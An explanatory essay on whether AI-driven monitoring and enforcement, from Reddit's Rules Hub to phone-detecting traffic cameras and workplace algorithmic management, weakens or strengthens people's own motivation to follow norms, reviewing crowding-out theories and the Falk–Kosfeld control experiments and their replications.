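# Could AI monitoring and enforcement weaken people's own motivation to follow norms?

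## What norm-following motivation is and what AI monitoring does

Reddit is a website of discussion forums, each with its own rules. Volunteer moderators write the rules and remove posts that break them, while members report breaches or object to them on the spot. For years moderators have also used Automod, a simple program that looks for set words and phrases. Reddit has now added Rules Hub, an optional tool in which a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) judges whether a post fits the intent of a forum's rule. Moderators decide whether the tool flags a suspected breach for them or removes the post at once. Reddit tested it in over 700 communities and planned a wider release for later in 2026, according to the technology site Android Authority.

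Suppose one of these forums forbids advertising. Before the software arrived, a member with a new book to sell kept quiet about it, partly because the rule seemed fair and partly because the others would have minded. Now the same member may start to treat whatever gets past the filter as allowed, and the others may stop objecting to adverts because they rely on the software to deal with them. But the software could also make members more willing to keep the rule, because the forum is tidier and they see that nearly everyone else keeps it. Economists and psychologists have spent half a century studying when outside control weakens people's own motivation and when it strengthens it, nearly always with humans as the controllers. Research on AI systems in that role is much newer.

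### The terms

A norm is a rule of behaviour that people in a group expect each other to follow and think they ought to follow. Bargain hunting is a habit rather than a norm, because people expect shoppers to do it but don't think they ought to. Norm-following motivation is a person's willingness to follow a norm when nobody is checking and they gain nothing by it. Much of the older research studies a slightly different motivation, the enjoyment of a task such as solving puzzles, and its findings do not necessarily apply to a sense of obligation.

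Monitoring means observing and recording what people do. Enforcement means attaching a penalty, block or loss to breaking a rule. "AI enforcement" here means any case in which an AI system or other algorithm does some or all of the monitoring, judging or penalising, so it includes fairly crude programs as well as language models.

Crowding out occurs when an outside incentive or control weakens a person's own motivation, and crowding in occurs when it strengthens that motivation. Neither term describes the net effect on behaviour. For example, if a fine for lateness makes 10 of a firm's 100 employees stop caring about punctuality but gets 30 habitual latecomers to arrive on time, punctuality improves even though crowding out has occurred.

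In 1970, before the effect now called crowding out had a name, the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* that paying blood donors could reduce the supply of blood. Later evidence on this claim has been mixed. The psychologist Edward Deci tested the general question in a small laboratory experiment in 1971. Students worked on a puzzle called the Soma cube in three sessions, and in the second session Deci paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. Partway through each session, the experimenter left the room on a pretext, and the researchers secretly watched how the students used the free time. The paid students spent more of it on the puzzle than the unpaid ones in the second session, but less in the third, when the pay had stopped. In the 1990s, the economist Bruno Frey brought the idea into economics and extended it from payments to supervision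 and law. He also named the effect, using a term economists already applied to public borrowing that displaces private investment. The name is usually dated to 1997, the year of Frey's book *Not Just for the Money*.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Had Deci stopped after the second session, he would have concluded that pay makes people keener on puzzles. The same trap awaits anyone who studies rules. Take a driver on a road with a camera that detects phone use:

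- (a) Does the driver leave the phone alone under the camera? This is behaviour while control is in force.
- (b) Does the driver pick it up again a mile further on, or after the authorities have taken the camera down? This is behaviour where control has ended or does not reach.
- (c) Does a passenger still say "put that away"? This is peer enforcement: members of a group criticising, reporting or penalising each other's breaches themselves.

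Only (b) and (c) bear directly on whether a norm erodes. People may behave better under a camera only because they fear a fine. Some experiments find that people behave worse under control, which shows that they dislike the control while it lasts, but the dislike may end when the control does. Unfortunately, (a) is by far the easiest to measure. An automated system produces data about the places where it operates, and a firm or police force that wants to know about other places has to collect that data separately.

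### Three games

Laboratory research on these questions relies mostly on three games, played for real money between strangers who usually stay anonymous.

In the principal-agent game, an agent receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a principal, who receives that amount, often doubled. Before the agent decides, the principal chooses whether to impose a minimum. A purely selfish agent gives exactly the minimum, or nothing if there is none, so imposing a minimum on selfish agents can only help the principal. If agents give less on average with a minimum than without one, the minimum has reduced voluntary giving by more than it has increased giving by selfish agents. This result concerns outcome (a), and experimenters who want to measure effects that persist after control ends have to add rounds without it.

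In the trust game, the first player may send any part of a sum to the second, and the experimenter triples whatever is sent. The second player then decides how much, if any, to return. Experimenters use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness. To add control, they let the first player demand a specific return and threaten to fine the second player for sending back less.

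The public goods game is for groups. In a typical version four players get 20 tokens each and choose how many to put into a common pot. A token that a player keeps is worth 1 to that player; a token in the pot pays 0.4 to every member of the group. Player $i$, who contributes $c_i$, therefore earns

$$20 - c_i + 0.4\,(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4).$$

A player who contributes a token loses 0.6 on balance, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. Each player ends with 32 if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. Many players are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as they believe most others do, so a few free riders can lower the whole group's contributions. Experimenters often add a stage in which players can pay to reduce one another's earnings. This lets them observe outcome (c), because punishers give up some of their own earnings and may get nothing back.

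### Where AI now monitors or penalises people

Workplaces have the best survey data on AI monitoring, but also the most confusing. Most of it concerns algorithmic management, the use of software to assign work and to evaluate or discipline workers, which human managers used to do. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. At least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers was in use at 90% of firms in the United States, an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. A firm counts even if its only tool is a program that draws up the shift rota or logs working time, and the tool need not contain any AI. Tools that penalise workers are much less common. Across all six countries, 14% of firms had software for sanctioning poor performance, compared with 23%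 that had software for rewarding good performance.

Surveys of workers show less monitoring. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that automatic systems record the working hours of 37% of EU workers, cameras monitor the activities of 14%, and software sets the work schedules of 24%. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025) compares eight such surveys. In one, 18% of EU workers said that a computer program monitors their performance to a large or some extent. In another, which covered more than 41,000 workplaces, only 7% reported using machines or computers to monitor performance or behaviour. Riso and colleagues attribute the gap between that 7% and the OECD's 79% to sampling and wording,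 because the OECD questioned managers in larger firms and counted any tool at all. They also distinguish systems that learn from data from those that follow fixed "if-then" rules, but the survey figures combine the two. The share of workers monitored or managed by AI in the strict sense, meaning systems that learn from data, must therefore be smaller than the headline figures, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

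Control is tightest for people who find their work through online labour platforms, such as freelance programmers and online teachers. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) covers almost 4,000 of them in 15 EU countries. Platforms track the time of 78%, monitor the communications of 67% and record the screens or keystrokes of 53%. Most also face sanctions if their work falls below a threshold. Between 20% and 27% work through platforms that suspend or dismiss people immediately, more than 40% get warnings first, and about a third face no such sanctions.

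On social media and online marketplaces, the people subject to control are users and sellers. An EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to file a record of each decision to remove or restrict something. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counted 3.8 billion records over six months, 43% of which the platforms had marked as fully automated. That percentage is weak evidence of how much enforcement on social media is automated. An independent monthly tally of the same records, also titled *DSA Transparency Database*, attributes most of the volume to a few marketplaces. Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month, and delisting a product is very different from correcting a person who broke a group's norm. The labels are also unreliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social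 Media Platforms*, examined the records of eight large social media platforms for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their own published reports describe heavy automation, and X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual although it made them almost instantly.

Volunteer moderators also automate enforcement. Reddit reported that its moderators removed over 81 million posts and comments in one reporting period, and that automated systems handled 68.6% of those removals. Much of that automation was Automod matching words, with no language model involved.

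Universities use proctoring software in remote exams to monitor candidates' webcams and screens and flag possible cheating. On the roads, cameras with image recognition check for phone use and unfastened seat belts. Ali's *Dubai drivers beware* reports that Dubai's police detected 27,756 violations with these cameras in October 2026. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a similar system in Australia. In 2024, Queensland's AI made 208.4 million assessments of possible phone and seat belt offences, sometimes more than one per photograph, from nine portable devices and twelve fixed lanes. It passed 2.7 million of them to human reviewers at the company that runs the cameras. The state's revenue office then checked the cases those reviewers forwarded before issuing any fines. The motoring site WhichCar counted about 114,000 fines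 for the year.

### How AI control differs from human control

Coverage is the most obvious difference. Police fine about 2,000 drivers a year for phone use across the West Midlands, an English region that includes Birmingham. In March 2026, AI cameras on two stretches of road there flagged 1,920 possible phone offences in two weeks, according to the West Midlands Combined Authority's *“Belt up and switch off” Mayor issues urgent warning*. Humans checked only a sample of the images, and no penalties followed because it was a trial. Automated systems can also miss many breaches even when they check everything. In figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected, Facebook put the recall of its automated moderation (the share of actual breaches that a system finds) at 0.52, so it missed about half.

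Coverage on this scale is possible because each extra check takes so little human work. Queensland's software cut the number of assessments that needed a human reviewer by 98.7%. Human monitoring has always meant sampling, because a manager doesn't have time to read every employee's messages. Sampling left most conduct to people's own motivation and to their colleagues, and AI monitoring leaves less to them. It may also make people's own motivation harder to see, since there are fewer unwatched moments in which it would show.

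An automated system also has little discretion. A police officer can excuse a driver who was on the way to a hospital, and a moderator can overlook a regular member's first slip, but a word filter cannot make such exceptions. Language models reduce this difference somewhat because they can apply the intent of a rule and distinguish a quoted insult from a real one. Interpreting a rule, however, is different from deciding to spare someone who has broken it. How much discretion remains depends on who acts on the system's output. In Queensland, roughly one reviewed assessment in 24 led to a fine, so people still did most of the final sorting. When a labour platform suspends accounts on the spot, nobody reviews the decision first.

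The last difference is that an algorithm has no evident intention towards the person it checks. When a supervisor starts checking one employee's expense claims, the employee learns that the supervisor suspects him. A driver has no reason to infer personal suspicion from a camera that photographs every car, though people can still resent the decision to install it and whoever made that decision. If monitoring hurts motivation mainly by signalling personal distrust, AI control should do less damage than human control. If the harm comes mainly from the loss of choice, replacing the supervisor with software should change very little.

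## Theories of why control can weaken or strengthen motivation

Psychologists and economists have offered several explanations for crowding out, including distrust and loss of choice. The explanations differ over who will react to control and whether the reaction will continue after control ends.

Suppose ten people pay into a shared fund. Seven give 20 each and three give nothing, so the fund collects 140. The organiser then sets a minimum payment of 5. The three free riders now pay 5 each, which would raise the total to 155 if the others kept paying 20. But the minimum annoys two of the seven, who cut their payments from 20 to 12. This removes 16, so the fund collects 139, slightly less than it did without the minimum.

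An organiser who compares 139 with 140 will think the minimum made almost no difference. The damage shows only if the organiser later drops the minimum, because the free riders then go back to giving nothing while the two annoyed givers may stay at 12.

| Givers who cut from 20 to 12 | Total while the minimum is in force | Total after it ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | 140 |
| Two | 139 | 124 |
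| Four | 123 | 108 |

Economists call the 16 or 32 that the givers withhold the "hidden costs of control". The figures in the last column hold only if these givers keep giving 12 after the minimum is removed. If they return to 20 as soon as it is removed, the fund collects 140 again and the minimum has had no lasting effect. A theory of crowding out therefore has to explain why a minimum would affect people who already give four times as much, and whether they keep giving 12 afterwards.

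### Lost autonomy

Edward Deci, who ran the puzzle experiment of 1971, went on to develop cognitive evaluation theory with the psychologist Richard Ryan. They proposed that people keep up an activity for its own sake as long as they feel competent at it and see themselves as the source of their own behaviour. A payment, a deadline or an inspection can change both perceptions. If people experience it as pressure towards a particular result, they come to see their behaviour as caused from outside, and their interest falls. If they take it as information that they are doing well, their interest grows. If it convinces them that they are bad at the task, they may give up. The same inspection can have any of these effects, depending on which aspect stands out to them.

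This theory doesn't require people to think badly of the controller. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012), a survey of fifty experiments, cites a study in which children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object. After the adult rewarded them with a toy, they helped 40% less often. Toddlers are unlikely to see a toy as a sign of distrust. The evidence is weaker for the claim that people come to attribute their behaviour to a different cause. In a 1972 experiment, rewards reduced ten-year-olds' interest in games, but when the researchers asked the children a week later why they had played, only 2 of the 36 rewarded children mentioned the reward.

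Norms pose a further problem for the theory, because Deci and Ryan built it around enjoyable tasks, and rewards do little harm to people's interest in dull ones. Few people enjoy queuing or filling in a tax return. The theory applies to such cases only if people can regard a duty they agree with as their own choice. Deci and Ryan later argued that people can.

Reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in the 1960s, needs no such extension. *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2026) cites a definition of it as an "unpleasant motivational arousal" that people feel when they lose a freedom or see it threatened. They want the freedom back, whether or not they ever planned to use it. This could explain why the two givers in the example pay 12. They never intended to pay less than 5, but the organiser has taken away their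 right to, and paying 12 shows that they still decide how much to give above that minimum.

The two theories make different predictions about what happens afterwards. Reactance should fade once people have their freedom back, which would return the fund to 140. Cognitive evaluation theory suggests the fund would be closer to 124, because Deci's paid students lost interest in the puzzle after the pay stopped.

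Economists use the term control aversion for doing something less, or being less willing to do it, when it is enforced than when it is voluntary. In Schmelz and Bowles's survey of 3,306 Germans, the feeling that enforcement "restricts my freedom" predicted control aversion better than anything else they measured for all five climate policies in the survey. They say they cannot show that the feeling causes the aversion.

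### Distrust answered in kind

Bruno Frey, who named crowding out, saw supervision as a breach of an unwritten bargain in which an employee works conscientiously and assumes that the employer trusts him to. When the employer starts checking, the employee learns that the employer did not trust him and feels he owes less in return. On this account, control should do more harm between people who know each other than between strangers, who had no such bargain.

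Falk and Fischbacher's *A Theory of Reciprocity* presents a general model in which people reward kind acts and punish unkind ones, even when doing so leaves them worse off. People judge an act's kindness by its consequences and the intention behind it. In the fund example, a minimum of 5 does no material harm to someone who gives 20, and it becomes an insult only when they consider why the organiser thought it necessary.

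Researchers have disagreed about how much people's responses to kind or unkind treatment depend on the intentions behind it. *Testing Theories of Reciprocity* lists four studies from the 1990s and 2000 in which intentions had a fairly small effect on how people repaid kindness, and two in which they had a significant effect on how people responded to unkindness. A further experiment, by Falk and colleagues, found large effects on both. People who resent control see it as unkind, so the evidence on unkindness applies to them, and it is more consistent than the evidence on kindness.

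If distrust is the whole explanation, control should damage motivation only in the relationship where it is used. An employee who resents his manager's checks would have no reason to start cheating customers, and he may forgive the manager if she drops the checks and apologises. In practice, this explanation is hard to separate from lost autonomy. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think both reduced motivation in the best-known experiment on the subject, by Falk and Kosfeld, in which many people gave less to a partner who had imposed a minimum.

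### Control as news

People who impose control often know something that those under it do not, and *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) models what happens when those people try to infer it from the control. For example, a manager may know that a job is tedious when a new worker does not. She expects him to lose heart, so she has more reason to supervise him closely than if the job were pleasant. The worker sees the close supervision, concludes that the job must be tedious, and becomes less keen on it. Supervision may still raise his effort while it lasts, though by less than the manager hoped. When it ends, he still thinks the job is tedious and does less than if nobody had supervised him.

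This chain of inference needs two conditions. First, the manager must know something the worker doesn't, so the effect should be weaker in standard jobs that everyone understands. Second, she must be more likely to impose control when what she knows is unfavorable. If she imposes it when what she knows is favorable, control raises motivation instead. For example, a laboratory that logs every visit to one freezer may convince its staff that the samples inside are valuable and deserve care.

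For norms, the most important thing people can learn from controls is how others behave. Sliwka (2007), in *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm and the Hidden Costs*, models a workforce of selfish people, fair people, and conformists, who behave fairly only if they believe that more than half of the people in the other two groups are fair. The employer knows the true share from watching many employees, but a new recruit does not. An employer who has found most people to be fair prefers to leave them alone, while one who has found most to be selfish prefers control. A conformist recruit who meets tight controls therefore concludes that most of the others are selfish and behaves selfishly too.

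In this model, trust can raise the employer's profit even if she would earn more by controlling any worker whose character she knew. This happens only when the share of conformists falls within a certain range. If there are too few, trust wins over too few people to offset what selfish workers take. If there are too many, even an employer with a low opinion of her staff would pretend to trust them, so a recruit could learn nothing from her choice.

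*Can Contracts Signal Social Norms?* (2013) reports an experiment on this idea. Before choosing between contracts, some principals saw how other agents had behaved in the past. When an informed principal chose a fixed wage, which leaves effort to the agent's goodwill, agents put in nearly 50% more effort than when an uninformed principal chose it. This supports Sliwka's claim that trust from someone who knows the facts is encouraging. It supports less directly the other half of the model, that control from such a person is discouraging.

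People also remember what they learned from a control after it is removed. A taxpayer who hears about stiff new penalties may conclude that tax evasion is common, and he will still remember this after the government repeals the penalties. In the fund, givers who had drawn a similar conclusion would stay at 12.

### When good conduct no longer shows good character

People also behave well because it makes them look good, to others or to themselves. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole showed how a reward or penalty can weaken this motive. An employee who is punctual at a firm with no fines for lateness shows that he is considerate, but if the fines are heavy, he may just want to avoid losing money.

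In their model, each person chooses an amount of good conduct, $a$, that makes the following sum as large as possible:

$$(v_a + v_y\,y)\,a \;-\; C(a) \;+\; x\,\big[\gamma_a\,E(v_a \mid a, y) - \gamma_y\,E(v_y \mid a, y)\big]$$

- $v_a$ is how much the person values good conduct for its own sake, and $v_y$ is how much the person values money.
- $y$ is the money at stake for each unit of good conduct. It can be a reward received or a fine avoided.
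- $C(a)$ is the cost of the conduct in time and effort.
- $E(v_a \mid a, y)$ is the estimate of $v_a$ that observers form when they see the conduct and know the incentive. $E(v_y \mid a, y)$ is their estimate of $v_y$, or how greedy the person is.
- $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_y$ are how much the person wants to look public-spirited and to avoid looking greedy.
- $x$ is visibility: how likely others are to see the conduct, how many hear of it and how long the record lasts.

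Observers see what people do but not why. When the monetary incentive $y$ is zero, people behave well only out of public spirit or a wish for a good reputation. As $y$ grows, good conduct depends more on how much people care about money, so observers learn less from it about their public spirit.

The model has a simple solution if public spirit and greed vary independently in bell-shaped distributions, if cost rises with the square of conduct ($C(a) = k a^2/2$) and if nobody minds looking greedy ($\gamma_y = 0$). Average conduct is then

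$$\bar a(y) = \frac{\bar v_a + \bar v_y\,y}{k} + \frac{x\gamma_a}{1+\theta^2 y^2}.$$

A bar marks an average, $k$ sets how steeply the cost rises, and $\theta$ is the spread of greed in the population divided by the spread of public spirit. The left fraction grows with the incentive, as standard economics predicts. The right fraction is the conduct motivated by concern for reputation, and it shrinks as the incentive grows.

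Bénabou and Tirole plot an example with $\bar v_a = 4$, $\bar v_y = 3$, $k = 1$ and $\theta = 0.2$. If people care a great deal about their reputation ($x\gamma_a = 44$), average conduct is 48 with no incentive, 41 with an incentive $y$ of 5, 43 with 10 and 53 with 15. If they care less ($x\gamma_a = 20$), average conduct is only 24 with no incentive, but an incentive of 5 raises it to 29. An incentive of 5 therefore lowers average conduct in the group that behaved better without it.

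They cite a Swedish experiment on blood donation as a close match. Of the women asked to become donors, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could pass the money on to a charity. Men's answers changed little. The charity option kept the payment but let donors show again that they weren't giving blood for the money, so lost autonomy alone can't easily explain why more women agreed.

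In the model, conduct recovers as soon as the incentive disappears, with the average returning to 48 when $y$ returns to zero. Lasting harm could arise through self-image, which Bénabou and Tirole treat the same way as reputation. People remember their actions better than their motives and judge their own character partly by what they have done. Someone who has only been punctual under threat of a fine has little evidence that he is a punctual person.

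### From a duty to a price

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call a further mechanism moral disengagement. People look for cues about what kind of situation they are in. Penalties and rewards are typical of markets, where it is acceptable to act in one's own interest. A person who sees a fine for lateness may stop asking whether being late is wrong and ask instead whether it is worth the money. The person learns nothing about the controller, the task or other people, and may not feel any less free.

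By their count, about half of the fifty experiments fit this explanation, more than fit any other, although many fit several and the classification rests on their own judgement. Some of the best evidence comes from games that a team of anthropologists and economists ran in fifteen societies. In one game, a player divided money with a passive recipient. In another, an onlooker could also pay to fine a player who gave too little. The possibility of a fine raised giving significantly in only two societies and lowered it in four. Followers of a world religion gave 23% more than others in the plain game, but when a fine was possible, that difference shrank to 7% of its original size. Players seem to have treated their religion as irrelevant once they could be fined.

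### The presence of control and its strength

Some of these mechanisms take effect whenever there is any control. Even a small fine can make a duty seem like something people can pay to avoid, and a required minimum of 1 may be as insulting as a minimum of 5. Other mechanisms, such as the loss of reputation in Bénabou and Tirole's equation, grow with the strength of the control. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call the first kind of effect categorical and the second marginal.

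They separate the effect of having a bonus from the effect of its size, using data from a public goods game that Irlenbusch and Ruchala ran with 192 German students. The highest contributor in a group could win a bonus. Purely selfish players would have contributed 25 with no bonus, 30 with a low bonus of 12 and 50 with a high bonus of 60. The students contributed 37, 38 and 53. Extending a straight line through the two bonus results gives a contribution of about 34.6 for a bonus close to zero. On this estimate, offering any bonus at all removed a fifth of the 12 that students had been giving beyond the selfish amount. Increasing the bonus reduced this extra giving further, because each added unit of bonus raised the students' contributions by 0.31, compared with 0.42 for selfish players. The estimate of the first effect is shaky, since it depends on a line through two points and contributions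 under the low bonus did not differ significantly from those under no bonus.

The high bonus raised contributions from 37 to 53, but the students then gave only 3 more than selfish players would have, compared with 12 more at the start. Researchers who check only whether behaviour improved will miss crowding out on this scale. To detect it, they need to know what selfish people would have done, which many experiments do not establish.

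The distinction also affects how strict a rule should be. If the presence of a minimum is what makes the two givers in the fund withdraw 16, a stricter minimum reduces goodwill no more than a mild one. At a minimum of 6, the free riders would pay 18 and the fund would be larger than before, at 142. After the minimum ended, though, the total would still be 124. Mild control works poorly under these assumptions because it causes the full loss of goodwill and adds little compliance.

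### How control can strengthen motivation

So far, the example has assumed that the seven givers keep giving 20 as long as nobody imposes a minimum. That may be too optimistic. If they are conditional cooperators, they may give less when they see three others giving nothing. Without a minimum, all seven might drift down to 12, for a total of 84, so the total of 139 with a minimum is good by comparison.

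Enforcement can stop the drift by changing what people expect of each other. A conditional cooperator is willing to contribute but doesn't want to be exploited. Once the rule compels free riders to contribute something, he has less to fear and can go on giving more than the rule requires. Because he chooses to give the extra amount, this is crowding in rather than obedience. This effect depends on his believing that the enforcement works and applies to everyone.

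A penalty can also remind people of what is at stake. Cardenas had Colombian villagers play a game about sharing a natural resource, similar to the problem they faced in real life. Without a fine, the villagers took 44% less than selfish players would have. With a small fine, they took 55% less than selfish players facing the same fine would have. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes note that raising the fine made almost no difference, so the effect came from having a fine rather than from its size. The villagers who faced fines also heard what level of use would be best for the group, which may account for some of the effect.

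Crowding in and Sliwka's account of crowding out both work through beliefs about other people, but in opposite directions. A new inspection regime implies that some people have been cheating and that cheating will now be harder. Which implication matters more should depend on what people believed before. People who thought everyone complied learn that they were wrong, while those who had long been annoyed by cheats learn only that someone is doing something about the problem.

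Schmelz and Bowles expected conditional cooperators to welcome enforcement of climate policies, but on the whole found the opposite. Telling some respondents that free riders would face penalties had virtually no effect on agreement. However, the survey measured attitudes to changes such as eating less meat, where people can hardly see whether their neighbours comply. Assurance that others will comply may work better where breaches are visible and annoying, as with litter and queue-jumping.

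### When the enforcer is a machine

Most of these theories assume a human controller. But each depends on a particular feature of the situation, so we can work out what should change when software does the checking.

Distrust should matter less if the software checks everybody. Falk and Fischbacher's theory was designed partly to explain why people respond differently to a person's action than to the same outcome from a random device, and such software is closer to the device. Employees may still resent the firm that installed it, but Frey's argument implies that they should resent a distant head office less than a supervisor who knows them. The prediction changes if a manager can choose whom the software checks, because that choice again reveals suspicion.

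Penalties can crowd out people's own motivation even when they signal less distrust. In an experiment by Houser and colleagues with 532 American students, one player asked another to return money, with a penalty for returning too little. When the request was large compared with the penalty, the threat reduced the amount returned, whether the first player had chosen to use the penalty or the experimenters had assigned it. Houser and colleagues concluded that the students treated the penalty as a price that excused selfishness. People can treat an automated fine as a price just as easily.

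Losing autonomy should matter as much under software as under human control, because an option is equally unavailable whether software blocks it or a supervisor forbids it. It may well matter more, because software that checks every expense claim gives an employee no chance to be honest unprompted, and the employee cannot persuade it to make an exception. Under cognitive evaluation theory, software could also strengthen motivation by giving prompt, useful feedback that makes people feel more competent. A driver might take a warning tone as help and a fine in the post as pressure, even if the same camera triggers both.

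Wider monitoring also makes good conduct less informative about a person's character. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, this effect depends on the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With the numbers used above, a fine of 100 for one breach in twenty gives an expected fine of 5, which halves the part of conduct that rests on reputation. Certain detection raises the expected fine to 100 and cuts that part to about a four-hundredth of its original size. While the monitoring lasted, people would behave very well, but they would do so to avoid the fine, and observers would learn almost nothing about their character.

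What employees learn about each other from a firm's monitoring decisions will depend on what led to those decisions. Sliwka's mechanism requires a controller who knows more than the people being controlled, and he mentions that large firms already use software to track performance across sites. If a firm tightens its rules after a year of complete records, employees have good reason to think that their colleagues misbehave, whereas switching the system off at that point would be credible evidence of good behavior. Employees can infer very little about their colleagues if the monitoring was on by default in a package the firm bought for other reasons.

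Automated enforcement has a mixed effect on crowding in. Machines should be good at giving assurance, provided that they catch most breaches and people know it. A conditional cooperator who worries about free riders should be more reassured by a system that checks everyone than by an overworked inspector. But a norm also requires people to think that they ought to follow the rule, and human enforcement is evidence that they do. A forum member who objects to an advert risks an unpleasant argument, so other members can see that she cares about the rule. When a filter removes the advert, nobody takes that risk. If the filter removes it before anyone sees the post, members don't learn that there was a breach. They may still expect everyone to comply but have less and less reason to believe that anyone cares about the rule.

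Telling the whole group about penalties may prevent them from weakening cooperation. Xiao and Houser ran a public goods game with 72 American students in which the experimenters, not other players, imposed the penalties. Weak penalties reduced cooperation when only the penalised player knew about them. The same penalties increased cooperation when the whole group learned that someone had been penalised, but not who. Automated systems usually notify only the person they penalise, but an operator could easily publish an anonymous record of each penalty to the group.

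## Laboratory experiments in which one person controls another

The best-known test of these theories is a principal-agent game that 418 students in Zurich played once, for money, with a stranger. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, gave each agent 120 points, worth about 12 euros, and gave the principal nothing. The agent chose how many points to give the principal, and the experimenters doubled that amount. The principal could impose a minimum, which was 5 points for one group of students, 10 for another and 20 for the rest. Each agent named two amounts, one for if the principal imposed the minimum and one for if not, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare how the same person responded to both.

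Principals earned much less when they imposed a low minimum. With a minimum of 5, agents gave an average of 25.1 points when left free and 12.2 when controlled, so principals earned about 50 points if they trusted the agent and about 24 if they imposed the minimum. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 23.0 and 17.5, so principals earned 46 and 35. With a minimum of 20, they earned about the same either way. Most principals seem to have expected this, since 26% imposed the minimum of 5 and 29% the minimum of 10, while about half imposed the minimum of 20.

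Most agents gave less under control at the two lower minimums. When the minimum was 5, 64% gave less, cutting their gifts from 32 points to 10 on average. Another 20% gave more, and 16% gave the same. When the minimum was 10, 57% gave less. Most of the agents who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

Falk and Kosfeld also ran variations with a minimum of 10. Agents who learned the principal's decision before making their own behaved much like those who had named two amounts in advance. But when the experimenters imposed the minimum instead of the principal, the negative effect disappeared. That result favours distrust over lost autonomy as the explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because agents who never had the wider choice may not have felt its loss.

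### What the repetitions found

Later researchers have confirmed one of Falk and Kosfeld's findings and mostly failed to reproduce another. Suppose an agent gives $g_0$ when left free and $g_1$ under a minimum of $m$. The effect of control on the gift is then

$$g_1 - g_0 = \max(m - g_0,\,0) + \big[\,g_1 - \max(m,\,g_0)\,\big].$$

The first term is the extra amount the minimum forces an agent to give if they would have given less than $m$. The second term, in square brackets, is the agent's reaction to being controlled. For example, an agent who goes from giving 0 to giving a minimum of 5 adds 5 to the first term and nothing to the second, while one who drops from 32 to 10 adds nothing to the first and −22 to the second. Hidden costs exist if the reactions are negative on the whole. They outweigh the gains from control only if they are also larger than the first term.

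In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) repeated the game three times with 364 students in Jena, in eastern Germany, and Trento, in Italy. They used the original software with small changes and almost the same instructions. The table shows average gifts and the share of agents who gave less under control.

| Sample | Minimum of 5: left free | Controlled | Gave less | Minimum of 10: left free | Controlled | Gave less |
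|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich (Falk and Kosfeld) | 25.1 | 12.2 | 64% | 23.0 | 17.5 | 57% |
| Jena, mixed subjects of study | 16.7 | 13.8 | 40% | 13.8 | 14.7 | 28% |
| Trento, mostly economics and business | 11.2 | 12.1 | 29% | 9.5 | 12.5 | 23% |
| Jena, mostly economics and business | 20.5 | 15.5 | 41% | 16.0 | 13.8 | 45% |

*Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011), the published version of this work, adds a fourth repetition and brings the total to 476 students. Hidden costs appeared again, but they were usually too small to make control a significant loss for the principal. In the second Jena sample, however, principals who imposed a minimum did worse on average at both levels. Each figure from the repetitions in the table also rests on only about 30 agents, compared with about 70 in Zurich, so a real loss of two or three points could easily go undetected.

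Still, the Zurich result looks like the exception. With a minimum of 5, the Zurich agents who resented control lowered the average amount given across the whole sample by 14 points, while those who gave more under control raised it by only 1.1. In Trento, the resentful agents lowered the average by 2.8 points and the others raised it by 3.7. Half of the Trento agents gave almost nothing when left free, so a minimum could get much more from them. Whether control raises the average therefore depends on how many people are selfish as well as on how the others react.

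Average gifts under a minimum of 5 were also similar everywhere, between 12.1 and 15.5 points. But average gifts without a minimum varied widely, from 11.2 in Trento to 25.1 in Zurich, so imposing one could reduce giving more in Zurich.

It is unclear why they had more. Referees suggested that students in formerly communist Jena might be more used to authority than the Swiss, judging by an international survey of how much people value self-expression. By that measure, Italians should have minded control more than the Jena students did, but they seemed to mind it less. Ploner and colleagues attributed the original result to characteristics of the particular participants, but could not say which characteristics mattered. They had no information about what the Zurich students were studying.

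### Paid and hypothetical choices

After the game, the students in Jena and Trento filled in a questionnaire from Falk and Kosfeld's study. It described five situations at work and asked how motivated they would be in each. Some students read a version in which the boss trusted the employee, and others read one in which the boss imposed controls. Those who read the version with controls reported lower motivation in all five situations, as Falk and Kosfeld had also found. Yet the students had shown little aversion to control in the game, where their own money was at stake.

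Ploner and colleagues then had another 228 students in Jena play the game for a flat 10 euros, whatever they chose. Average gifts fell from 21.4 points to 16.8 under a minimum of 5 and from 27.8 to 20.6 under a minimum of 10. This time, the minimums lowered some students' gifts by significantly more than they raised others'.

When the money is imaginary, people seem to overstate how well they would behave if nobody made them, and so they overstate how much good behaviour control would destroy. In the two paid Jena samples with a possible minimum of 10, free agents gave 13.8 and 16.0 points, about half of the 27.8 that free agents gave when the money was imaginary. Gifts under control were also higher with imaginary money, but by a smaller amount. Exaggerated anger at control is a less convincing explanation, because real money makes generosity costly but not anger, since an agent who gives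 less keeps more.

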